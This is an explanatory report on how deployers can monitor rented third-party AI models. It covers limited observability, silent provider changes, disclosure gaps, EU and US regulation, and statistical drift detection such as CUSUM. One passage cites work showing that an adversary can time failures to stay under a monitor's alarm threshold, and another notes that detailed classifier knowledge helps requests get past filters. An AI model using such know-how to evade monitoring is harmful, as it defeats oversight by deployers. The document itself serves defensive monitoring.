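# How firms can monitor third-party AI models whose providers disclose little

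## What a deployer can observe of a model it does not own

Monitoring a third-party AI model means checking, while it is in use, that it still does the work a firm rented it for. The rented model is usually a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which firms build many applications. The company that trains or serves the model is the provider, and the firm that uses it in its own product or work is the deployer. The model stays on the provider's servers. The deployer sends requests to an endpoint, a network address for one named model, and gets back text or speech and a few numbers. It has to work out from these and its own records whether something has gone wrong. The deployer's monitoring layer is the software and staff that record, check and, where needed, stop what the model does.

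Travelers, a large American insurer, runs a deployment of this type. Its AI Claim Assistant is a voice service that takes calls about car damage. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026), it answers questions about the caller's policy and helps the caller decide whether to file a claim. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Travelers chose OpenAI's models after extensive testing and benchmarking. Travelers then connected them to its claims systems and internal tools, so the assistant also submits claims. By June, OpenAI (2026) had reported that the service expanded from eight states to the whole country within two months, and that 85–90% of the customers who use it complete their filing through it. This figure comes from the vendor and measures only completion, so it would include any callers who filed after hearing something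 false about their coverage.

### One request from end to end

Suppose a customer writes to an insurer's assistant to ask whether his policy pays for a rental while his car is being repaired after a crash. The insurer's software receives the message before the model does and can log its full text, the time and the policy number. The software then searches the insurer's own documents for relevant passages, a step called retrieval, and can log which passages it found and which edition of the policy wording they came from.

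Next the software assembles the prompt, which is the whole text sent to the model. It begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the insurer writes and the customer never sees. These might tell the model to answer only from the policy text and to pass the customer to a person if anyone is hurt. The rest of the prompt consists of the retrieved passages, the question, and a list of tools the model can request, such as one that opens a claim. The insurer can keep an exact copy of the prompt and has good reason to, because all further processing happens on someone else's machines.

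Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists a request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic among the components that surround a model on the provider's side. The insurer cannot observe these directly, but it can see some of their effects. If a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.2, a current Anthropic model, the response carries the stop reason "refusal" and a category. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* explains that the deployer can also have Anthropic's servers retry the request on an older model. That model then answers the customer without the reasoning Fable 5.2 had built up earlier in the conversation. The log therefore needs both the model name the insurer requested and the one returned, though the insurer relies on the provider to report the returned name accurately.

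The model itself reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each next token it computes a score *z* for every candidate. The sampling logic turns the scores into probabilities, using a setting called temperature, *T*, and draws one token at random according to them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99.9% at 0.1. The model therefore gives nearly the same answer each time at a low temperature, but at a higher one it can answer the rental question correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday even though nobody has changed anything.

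Many current models also write a reasoning trace, text in which they work through a problem before answering. Providers often hide or summarise it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company does not expose the raw trace. The deployer can request a summary and gets a count of the tokens the trace used. In a worked example in OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, 128 of the 148 output tokens are reasoning, so the visible answer is about a seventh of the output the deployer pays for.

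According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning trace in readable form. A different model writes a summary, which most of the newer models omit unless the deployer asks for it. Responses also include the full trace in encrypted form, in a field that the deployer must return unchanged on the next turn of the conversation. An insurer that stores its responses therefore has the complete reasoning in its database but cannot read it. The summary may help an engineer find a bug, but it is weak evidence of what led to the answer because it is a second model's paraphrase.

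The insurer receives the response's text, token counts and status, and can time the response. If the customer asks the assistant to open a claim, the model only returns the name of a tool and the details to fill in, and the insurer's software carries out the action. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that the deployer's application executes the tool. The insurer has the most control at this point, because it sees the action before it happens and can refuse it. It gives up that control when it switches on tools that run on the provider's side, such as the hosted shell (a command line for running programs) listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page on the company's flagship model.

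The insurer often still lacks ground truth, the correct answer or verified outcome against which it could score the output. It may learn whether the policy covered the rental when an adjuster settles the claim weeks later. But if the assistant wrongly answered that it didn't, the customer may never ask again, and the insurer never learns of the mistake.

### Outputs, probabilities and weights

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access that an outside observer can have to a model. With black-box access, the observer sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds log probabilities, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token. White-box access gives the observer the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and with them everything the model computes internally.

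In practice, a deployer can detect small changes in a model much more easily with grey-box access than with black-box access. Suppose an update shifts the scores in the example above from 2 and 1 to 2 and 1.1. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability falls from 73.1% to 71.1%, and its log probability from −0.313 to −0.341. A deployer with grey-box access can see this shift in a single response, provided the endpoint's numerical noise is smaller than the shift. A deployer with black-box access sees the same word most of the time before and after the update, and needs a great many repeated queries to notice the change. At a temperature near zero, it would see no difference.

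Chauvin and colleagues note that only a fraction of public endpoints return log probabilities, and those for the strongest models do not. OpenAI tells users of its GPT-6 family to remove the temperature and log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons, and users cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They can in some cheaper models in the family, which appears to leave a deployer the choice between reasoning and log probabilities. Anthropic likewise tells users of Fable 5.2 to omit temperature. A firm that rents GPT-6 Astra can neither see log probabilities nor choose the temperature, which is less access than researchers tend to assume. The black-box user whom Chauvin and colleagues describe cannot see probabilities but can still choose the temperature.

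A firm that wants access to the weights can run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, on its own machines. It can then compare the weight file's checksum with last month's to know for certain whether the model has changed, but it can't use the checksum to tell whether the model's answers are correct.

### Four failures, and the deployer's own mistakes

A deployer can see almost everything it needs to tell whether an endpoint is down or slow, because error codes and waiting times reach its own software. The tools for watching them are much older than foundation models. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls this operational monitoring and distinguishes it from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. A monitor that watches only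 for failed connections will miss a response that arrives empty. For example, an OpenAI reasoning model can use up its whole token allowance on reasoning and return the status "incomplete" with no visible text, so the customer sees a blank and the deployer still pays for the tokens.

A wrong answer can be prompt, fluent and complete, as when the insurer's assistant tells a customer that his policy pays for a rental when it doesn't. To catch such errors, the insurer needs a detector: a rule, classifier or model that flags outputs or actions as likely failures. A simple rule might check that each sum of money in the answer also appears in the retrieved passages. A judge model, which is a language model that assesses another model's output, can look for subtler errors but can itself be wrong. Two rates describe a detector's performance: its recall, the share of real failures it flags, and its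 false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs it flags. Measuring either rate requires ground truth for at least a sample of cases, so the shortage of ground truth makes it harder to evaluate the detector as well as the assistant.

A change in the model behind the endpoint is even harder to detect from a single answer. Chauvin and colleagues list many changes a provider can make, including fine-tuning the model (training it further), quantising it (storing the weights less precisely, which saves money), editing its own system prompt, and changing the underlying hardware and routing. A change that the provider has not announced to its users is a silent change. To notice one, the deployer has to compare answers over time, often using a probe set, a fixed set of test prompts that it sends to the endpoint repeatedly.

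The obvious precaution is to request a pinned version rather than an alias. A pinned version is a model name, traditionally a dated one, that the provider says will not change, while an alias is a name that moves to newer models. When Anthropic still offered aliases ending in "-latest", it typically moved them within a week of a new release and advised against using them in production. A name's format does not reliably show whether it is pinned. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned version, although claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol, but OpenAI lists gpt-6-astra, which also has no date, as a snapshot, its word for a fixed version.

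Pinning a model's name also does not guarantee constant behaviour. Anthropic promises constant weights but says that the router, classifiers and sampling logic can change and that such updates occasionally alter behaviour. In August 2026 it updated one safety classifier on its own platform first, with the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow, so for a while the filter in front of a model depended on where a firm had rented it. In 2025, users of OpenAI's o3 model complained in a thread on the company's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, that they were not receiving summaries they had requested. OpenAI's staff blamed a change that they had since rolled back, but some users replied that the fault persisted. Developers could spot this fault because the summary field was empty, but a slight decline in answer quality leaves no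 missing data in the logs to alert them.

The remaining failure occurs in agents, systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools over several steps. An insurer's agent might read a policy, open a claim, change the customer's bank details and order a payment. Each call can look reasonable alone even when the sequence amounts to fraud, and the final message to the customer can be faultless. A monitor for agents therefore has to examine the trace, which is the ordered record of model calls, tool calls and results, and check what each tool call would do before it runs. OpenAI has its own misalignment monitoring for GPT-6 Astra, but it runs asynchronously, so a deployer cannot count on it to block an action.

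Many problems that look like model faults start with the deployer. The retrieval system may have fetched last year's policy wording, which the model then repeated accurately. A colleague may have edited the system prompt. A firm that moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without setting the effort level (how much work the model puts into a response) gets a higher default, and Anthropic notes that the only signs of the change are different cost, latency and results. OpenAI strongly recommends that users of GPT-6 Astra audit the files they give it, because the model can be more sensitive than its predecessors to instructions in them.

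An engineer can use saved prompts to tell these causes apart. If she adds the correct passage to a saved prompt, resends it and gets the right answer, retrieval was probably at fault. The probe set also helps because it bypasses retrieval and doesn't depend on what customers ask. If its results match last month's while complaints rise, the cause is more likely to be the insurer's documents, its code or a change in customers' questions, although the probes may have missed whatever changed. If old prompts that used to get right answers start to get wrong ones, that suggests a problem with the endpoint. In any of these cases, a single replay is weak evidence because answers vary by chance.

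### What counts as real time

A monitor works in "real time" here if it reports a failure while the report can still help. How long that is depends on the failure.

A check must catch a wrong answer before it reaches the customer. A typed answer can wait a second or two for a check if the insurer holds back the whole text instead of showing it word by word. Speech leaves less time because callers notice delay, which is why OpenAI lists voice among the common uses for its "none" setting, in which the model does not reason at all. A judge model that needs several seconds can still review the call afterwards, and the insurer can ring the customer back, but the customer will already have heard the wrong answer.

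An agent's action must be checked before it takes effect, and how strict that deadline is depends on whether anyone can undo the action. An error in a draft claim waiting in a queue does little harm, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, which justifies a slow check or a human signature. The conversation doesn't have to stop during the wait. OpenAI's GPT-6 models, for example, can continue with independent parts of a request while the deployer's software is still running a tool call.

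The damage from a silent model change grows with traffic, so a deployer handling many requests has less time to catch it. OpenAI's account of the insurer Travelers mentions catastrophes that bring more than 100,000 claims in a few days. Spread over four days, that is about 1,000 claims an hour. If an assistant handled all of them and a silent change made it mislead 2% of callers, it would mislead about 20 people an hour. If a monitor detected the change after three hours, the insurer would have about 60 customers to call back. If the insurer relied on a weekly review, all the claims would already be in, and it would have about 2,000 to call back.

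## What providers disclose, and what laws and contracts require

If a provider announced every model change in advance, an insurer using the model would not need to look for unannounced ones. Providers publish a good deal about their models, and laws and contracts can require them to disclose more. Most of these documents are written for other readers, so a deployer needs to know which ones help it monitor the model.

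### What the companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly count of what model companies make public. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's, from public documents, using an AI agent to help them search. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then clarify or correct their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a score therefore depends partly on how much work a company put into the exercise.

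The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of seven companies averaged 36, slightly below the overall average. This group includes Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, from which many firms rent their models.

In 2024 the average was 58. Much of the fall may come from changes in how transparency was measured, because the researchers wrote 55 new questions, reworked 36, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI to the companies assessed. Individual disclosures give better evidence of a real decline. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but it no longer does. The number of companies willing to submit a report also halved, from 14 to seven.

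Only a handful of the 100 questions matter to a firm that monitors a rented model:

| What the Index asks the company to disclose | What a deployer can do with the answer |
|---|---|
| A protocol for versioning and deprecation | Plan for the date when a pinned version disappears |
| A change log for the model | Compare its dates with a shift in probe results |
| The quantisation of the model in its five main distribution channels | Judge whether the same name means the same model on different clouds |
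| A policy on keeping and deleting data | Know how long the provider could help to reconstruct a disputed request |
| Major security incidents involving the model | Check its own logs for the same period |
| Access to the intermediate tokens, such as reasoning | Know whether its staff can read how the model reached an answer |

A deployer that ranked vendors by total score would be ranking them largely on matters outside the table. Thirty-four of the questions concern training data, computing power and other resources that went into the model, and companies earned an average of 9.2 points on them. They averaged 17.8 out of 36 on how people use the model and what rules apply to them. The total also may not reflect a vendor's results on the items in the table. Anthropic disclosed enough on all but two of the questions that OpenAI did, but one of those two was the policy on keeping and deleting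 data, which a deployer needs when it investigates an old complaint.

A company could get full marks in the table and still not disclose everything a deployer needs. Its change log could cover the model but omit the router and filters around it. None of the Index's one-line definitions mentions log probabilities. Published test results are also a poor substitute for a deployer's own tests, because a model can do well on questions it has already seen. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model.

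Incomplete incident reporting makes it hard for deployers to learn from failures at other firms. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 organisations and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It rates progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leading organisations and limited among the rest. Companies report some security incidents voluntarily but often overlook broader harms to users, and outsiders don't know how common serious incidents are. An insurer that finds its assistant misquoting policies therefore can't look up whether other customers of the same model have the same problem. The Partnership on AI also observes that disclosure is becoming more private. This leaves the public less informed, but it could help deployers if providers shared their private reports with customers.

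### What an uptime promise leaves out

Providers' promises about a model version usually cover less than customers would like. Anthropic's, as described earlier, covers only the weights. If a customer's assistant begins to refuse ordinary questions after a classifier update, Anthropic has not broken that promise. Pinning also lasts only until the provider retires the version. The deployer then has to move to another model, and its months of probe results describe a model it can no longer use. It needs enough notice to run both versions side by side and record the new one's normal behavior.

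Promises about availability are easier to enforce, because both sides can count errors. A cloud service typically defines uptime by the share of requests, or of minutes, in which it responded without a server error:

$$\text{uptime} = 1 - \frac{\text{failed requests}}{\text{all requests}}$$

Suppose an insurer's assistant sends 1,000 requests an hour, or 720,000 in a 30-day month, and the provider promises 99.9% uptime. Up to 720 requests can fail before the provider owes the insurer anything. If every request succeeds but a change behind the endpoint makes 2% of the answers wrong, the insurer gives 14,400 wrong answers that month while the provider's uptime is 100%. An empty response could also count as a success if the contract defines failures only as server errors.

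The usual remedy is a service credit, a discount on the bill. At one cent per request, the month's bill is $7,200, and a 10% credit would be $720. Calling back even a few hundred customers would cost more. The credit gives the provider some reason to keep the service running, but it does not cover the deployer's losses from a bad answer.

Providers understandably promise uptime but not accuracy, because the accuracy of an answer depends on the deployer's prompt and documents as well as the model, and often nobody knows the correct answer. A narrower promise would be easier to test. The provider and customer could agree on a set of test prompts, a minimum score and a notice period, so that a fall in the score would trigger an investigation without any argument about individual answers. A small customer that accepts standard terms online is unlikely to get such a promise, but it can keep its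 own copy of every prompt and response so that it doesn't depend on how long the provider keeps logs.

A right to audit is of limited use for monitoring model behaviour. Auditors can check whether a provider has procedures for approving changes and whether its staff followed them in a sample of cases. But an insurer that wants to know which filters were active during a particular customer's call needs a record of that request, and the contract has to require the provider to supply one.

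### The European Union's AI Act

Some of these terms have different meanings in the AI Act. Under the Act, the company that trains a foundation model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and a firm that builds an application on that model can be the provider of an AI system. The deployer is anyone who uses the system in their work, and one firm can be both provider and deployer of the same system.

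Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a model company to give firms that build on its model, such as a bank making a tool to assess loan applicants, enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. The company must also keep the documentation up to date. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means needed to integrate it, and information about the training data where applicable. The bank can use this to limit input length or rule out an unsuitable task. The annex does not list log probabilities, the precision at which the company stores the weights it serves, or advance notice of a new filter. Article 53 also protects trade secrets, so the company and the bank may disagree about how much detail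 the listed items require.

The bank becomes the provider of the loan tool when it puts the tool into service under its own name, even if only its own staff use it. Under Article 25, a firm that builds nothing from scratch also takes on a provider's duties if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or uses a general system for a high-risk purpose. A bank would do the last of these if it started scoring loan applicants with a general office assistant.

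Annex III of the Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Its insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so it excludes an assistant that answers questions about car-damage claims. The duties described below would therefore not apply to the insurer in the earlier example.

As provider of a high-risk system, the bank must run post-market monitoring under Article 72 and write a plan for it. It has to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers, and use them to check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements. The bank can't rely on the model company's dashboards for this monitoring, because they can't show whether the bank's applicants received sound assessments.

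Article 26 also requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation and assign competent people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. When a tool runs on a vendor's servers, this duty may not cover logs that the deployer needs but never receives. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

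Article 25 is the Act's most useful provision for a firm that cannot inspect a model. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. A bank could use this to ask for change notices or log probabilities. The article does not specify how much access is necessary, and it also protects trade secrets.

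According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, days before they would have applied. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, as the law firm CMS notes.

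| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for firms that build on a model (Article 53, Annex XII) | The model company | 2 August 2025 |
| Monitoring and log-keeping for stand-alone high-risk systems (Article 26) | The deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for high-risk systems built into regulated products | The deployer | 2 August 2028 |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | The provider of a high-risk system | In practice, probably with the high-risk rules |

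Article 72's start date is unclear because the article is in Chapter IX, not in the chapter that was postponed. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026) shows that the general application date did not change, which would mean Article 72 has been in force since August 2026. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, so a bank would have little to do under it until the rules for those systems begin. When the Future of Privacy Forum compiled its timeline in July, the European Commission still had to give firms guidance on post-market monitoring. For now, a European deployer that builds on a rented model has a right to documentation but, in most cases, no duty under the Act to monitor.

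### What American bank supervisors expect

Banks have long used models they can't inspect, such as credit scores and fraud detectors bought from vendors. For 15 years the main American guidance on model risk was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

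Under the new guidance, the principles of model risk management apply even when a vendor withholds its code, data and methods. The bank, or an outside party it hires, should validate the product by learning what it can about its design, development data and performance. The bank should then keep monitoring the model and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. If the model's theory is hard to examine, the bank can compare its results with those of other models. If the bank must start using a model before finishing validation, it can limit that use or monitor performance more closely.

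A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as too new and fast-moving. The guidance therefore does not cover the vendor models that banks find hardest to inspect, although its advice would suit a firm that rents a foundation model. In the footnote, the agencies ask banks to use their own risk management to decide the controls for such tools. Even where the guidance applies, the agencies do not enforce it as such, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, announced that a request for information on how banks use AI would follow.

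The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for examiners who evaluate how banks use "super intelligence", the American government's new name for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of a failure. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may need stricter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

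Under the OCC's framework, validating a system once may not be enough if model updates, prompts or third-party modifications can change its behaviour, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that examiners may also consider whether a bank relies on a third party's model when they judge how risky a use is. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct significant actions by an AI system, and having procedures to suspend the system or reverse harmful actions.

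The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks still need to read it, because examiners can ask about anything in it. Regulators seem to have begun asking such questions before it came out. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) carried a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that American regulators were asking banks how they limit and monitor AI agents, whether they can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down. The agencies declined to comment.

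A bank can answer most of those questions itself, because it controls the agent's permissions, can store the trace, and can require a person to approve a payment. It needs the provider for information about design, training data and upcoming changes. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) suggests that banks use the contract to define what an agent may do in terms that someone can test, to make the provider keep the information in the bank's inventory of AI systems current, and to require reports of any action outside the agreed limits. The OCC does not require these terms, which are a law firm's suggestions to clients with bargaining power.

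### Why providers withhold information, and the replies

Companies gave Wan and colleagues several reasons for staying out of the Index. One said its team was too busy, another that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and a third that such transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells mainly to businesses. However, the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This is a small sample, but it shows that such companies can be relatively transparent.

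Security is a better reason for withholding details. An attacker who knows exactly what a safety classifier blocks can word a request to get past it. But a deployer rarely needs that much detail. To interpret a jump in refusals, it needs to know which component changed and when. Anthropic announced its August 2026 classifier update without publishing how to defeat the classifier, so a provider can give customers useful notice at little risk.

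Providers also regard the way they run a model as a trade secret. Quantisation and routing affect their costs, and a competitor could learn from both. Providers could address this concern by sharing the details with customers under a confidentiality agreement, as suppliers in other industries do. IBM's 95 points are weaker evidence that a provider loses little by being open, because IBM had already published the weights of the model it was scored on. It therefore gave away less by answering the remaining questions than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

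The strongest argument for withholding information is that rivals could use it to copy a model, but this applies to only some kinds of information. A rival can train its own model to imitate another's outputs, and log probabilities and full reasoning traces give it much more to imitate than finished answers do. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons when it first hid its models' raw reasoning in 2024. If a deployer wants log probabilities for monitoring, the provider could reduce the risk by returning them only for a small, fixed set of probe prompts, which would be of little use for training. Change logs and retirement dates would not help a rival copy a model, so this concern gives providers no reason to withhold them.

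### Whether the served model matches its documents

Even if a provider published the precision of its model's weights, dated every change and promised in the contract to serve one fixed version, an insurer using the model would still have only the provider's word for which version answered its requests. A routing error could send some of the traffic to an older version under the current version's name, and the provider's documents would still accurately describe what it meant to serve. An auditor could inspect the servers to confirm which version was running, but only for the day of the visit.

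A firm that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company can check the hosted model by downloading the published weights, running a reference copy on its own machines for a few test prompts, and comparing the two sets of answers. Nobody outside the provider has a reference copy of a closed model, so a deployer can only compare the endpoint's current answers with those it saved earlier, and some will differ by chance.

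## What statistics allow a deployer to infer from outputs

A deployer can test whether chance could explain the differences between an endpoint's current answers and those saved from a period when the service worked well. The deployer treats the two sets as samples and asks whether the same failure rate could plausibly have produced both. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests reducing each interaction to a single score and tracking that score over time. For an insurer's assistant, the score might record whether the answer was correct, whether the model refused, or whether a person had to correct it. Software can count refusals easily, but scoring correctness requires ground truth, so a deployer usually has correctness scores for only a small share of answers.

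### How many answers it takes to see a decline

Suppose the insurer's assistant used to answer 90% of questions correctly and now answers 87% correctly. The insurer scores *n* answers from each period. An answer that is right with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the difference between the two measured accuracies has the standard error

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

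A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance in 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. The insurer also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of an alarm when accuracy really has fallen. For that, the true fall has to exceed the alarm threshold by another 0.84 standard errors. Setting the fall equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the formula behind Select Statistics' online calculator:

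$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0900+0.1131)}{0.0009} \approx 1{,}770$$

The insurer therefore needs about 1,770 scored answers from each period. At 1,000 requests an hour, these arrive in less than two hours, but a reviewer who spends three minutes on each would need about 89 hours to score them. Larger falls take far fewer answers to detect because the formula divides by the square of the fall. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the British research unit MRC CBU, gives 201 answers per group for a fall from 90% to 80%.

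If the insurer has already scored so many old answers that the 90% figure is practically certain, only the new sample adds noise. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required* then gives about 840 as the number of new answers needed.

A probe set needs even fewer questions, because it repeats the same ones and only those whose result changes add noise. If 5% of the probes go from right to wrong between two runs and 2% go from wrong to right, the net fall is still three points, but the variance per question drops from 0.203 to 0.069 and about 600 probes are enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison. In its example, which makes different assumptions about the scores, a test needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference.

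Miller also shows that repeating each question helps when a test has few questions. With 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions.

These figures assume that each question provides independent evidence. Twenty questions about one policy document don't, since the model may misread a single clause and get all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, so each question provided about a ninth as much evidence as an independent one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's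 finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small. If the insurer's standard error is half what it should be, about a third of its comparisons will give a false alarm instead of one in twenty. The insurer can avoid this by treating each document or conversation as the unit of analysis.

### Faults that affect few requests

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests barely changes average accuracy. A deployer that reviews 373 random requests has a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, since the chance that *n* requests are all free of it is 0.992 to the power *n*. If the deployer relies on a detector that catches 80% of cases, it needs 467 requests for the same chance. To detect a doubling in the fault's rate, it needs about 2,900 scored requests from each period.

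A sample with no failures puts only an upper limit on the true failure rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* requests is about *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>, which is 5% when *np* is about 3. The sample therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/*n*. After 3,000 requests without a failure, the rate could still be close to 0.1%, or about 720 bad answers a month for an assistant that handles 720,000 requests a month.

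Random sampling is also a slow way to find a fault that is concentrated in one group. Suppose 4% of callers speak Spanish and the assistant misleads one in five of them, which again makes 0.8% of all calls. A reviewer who samples only Spanish calls needs 14 of them for the same 95% chance of finding the fault. But the insurer has to think of checking that group, so it helps to draw part of every review from small groups of customers.

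### Testing every hour

An insurer that runs a test every hour at the 5% level runs 8,760 tests a year and gets about 438 false alarms even if the model never changes. If it tracks 20 independent scores instead of one, the chance of at least one false alarm in each round rises from 5% to 64%. Running many comparisons also distorts public rankings of models. In *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in one ranking lost statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons.

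The insurer could make its threshold stricter. To average one false alarm a year, it would need to run each hourly test at a significance level of about 0.011%. To keep 80% power at that level, it would need about 5,000 scored answers on each side instead of 1,770.

Sequential methods use the data more efficiently, because they carry evidence over from one hour to the next. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard one in factories, and JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends it for small shifts and gradual drift. Suppose the insurer scores 100 random answers an hour. At 90% accuracy, the hourly result has a standard deviation of three points, so a fall to 87% is a shift of one standard deviation. Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be the number of standard deviations by which hour *t* falls below 90%. CUSUM keeps a running total,

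$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k),$$

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* is usually half the shift that the firm wants to detect, here 0.5. If three successive hours come in at 87%, 86% and 91%, the total goes from 0 to 0.5, then 1.33, then back to 0.5. A few bad hours soon wash out, while a lasting fall keeps adding to the total.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an average of 465 samples between false alarms for a chart with a limit of 5 that is set to detect a shift of one standard deviation. With hourly samples, that is about 19 false alarms a year. A real fall to 87% triggers an alarm after about ten hours on average. Testing each hour's sample separately, with the threshold set for equally rare false alarms, would take about two days to detect the same fall.

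The figure of 465 applies to independent samples with a known baseline, but real traffic follows daily and weekly patterns. A deployer can instead set the alarm threshold from its own history. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) ran five detection methods, including CUSUM, and used only conversations in which nothing had changed to set their thresholds. For each method, it chose the most sensitive threshold that kept false alarms below a fixed limit. An insurer could do the same with data from months it has good reason to think were stable.

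Another type of sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole period without assuming that requests are independent. Suppose the insurer tolerates a failure rate of 1% and wants to notice a rise to 3%. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 3 after each failure (0.03/0.01), and multiplies it by about 0.98 after each sound answer (0.97/0.99). As long as the chance of failure stays at or below 1% on every request, the score does not tend to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. If the true rate is 3%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 230 requests.

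*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) develops a version that covers many possible failure rates at once. It also shows that an attacker who times failures to stay below the alarm threshold can cause some extra failures unnoticed, but only up to a limit that grows roughly with the square root of the length of the monitoring period.

### Estimating failures from an imperfect detector

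In practice a detector does most of the scoring, so the insurer counts flags and has to work out the number of failures from them. Let *π* be the true failure rate, *r* the recall, and *s* the specificity, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The share of answers flagged, *f*, combines real failures that the detector catches with sound answers that it flags by mistake:

$$f = r\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{f+s-1}{r+s-1}$$

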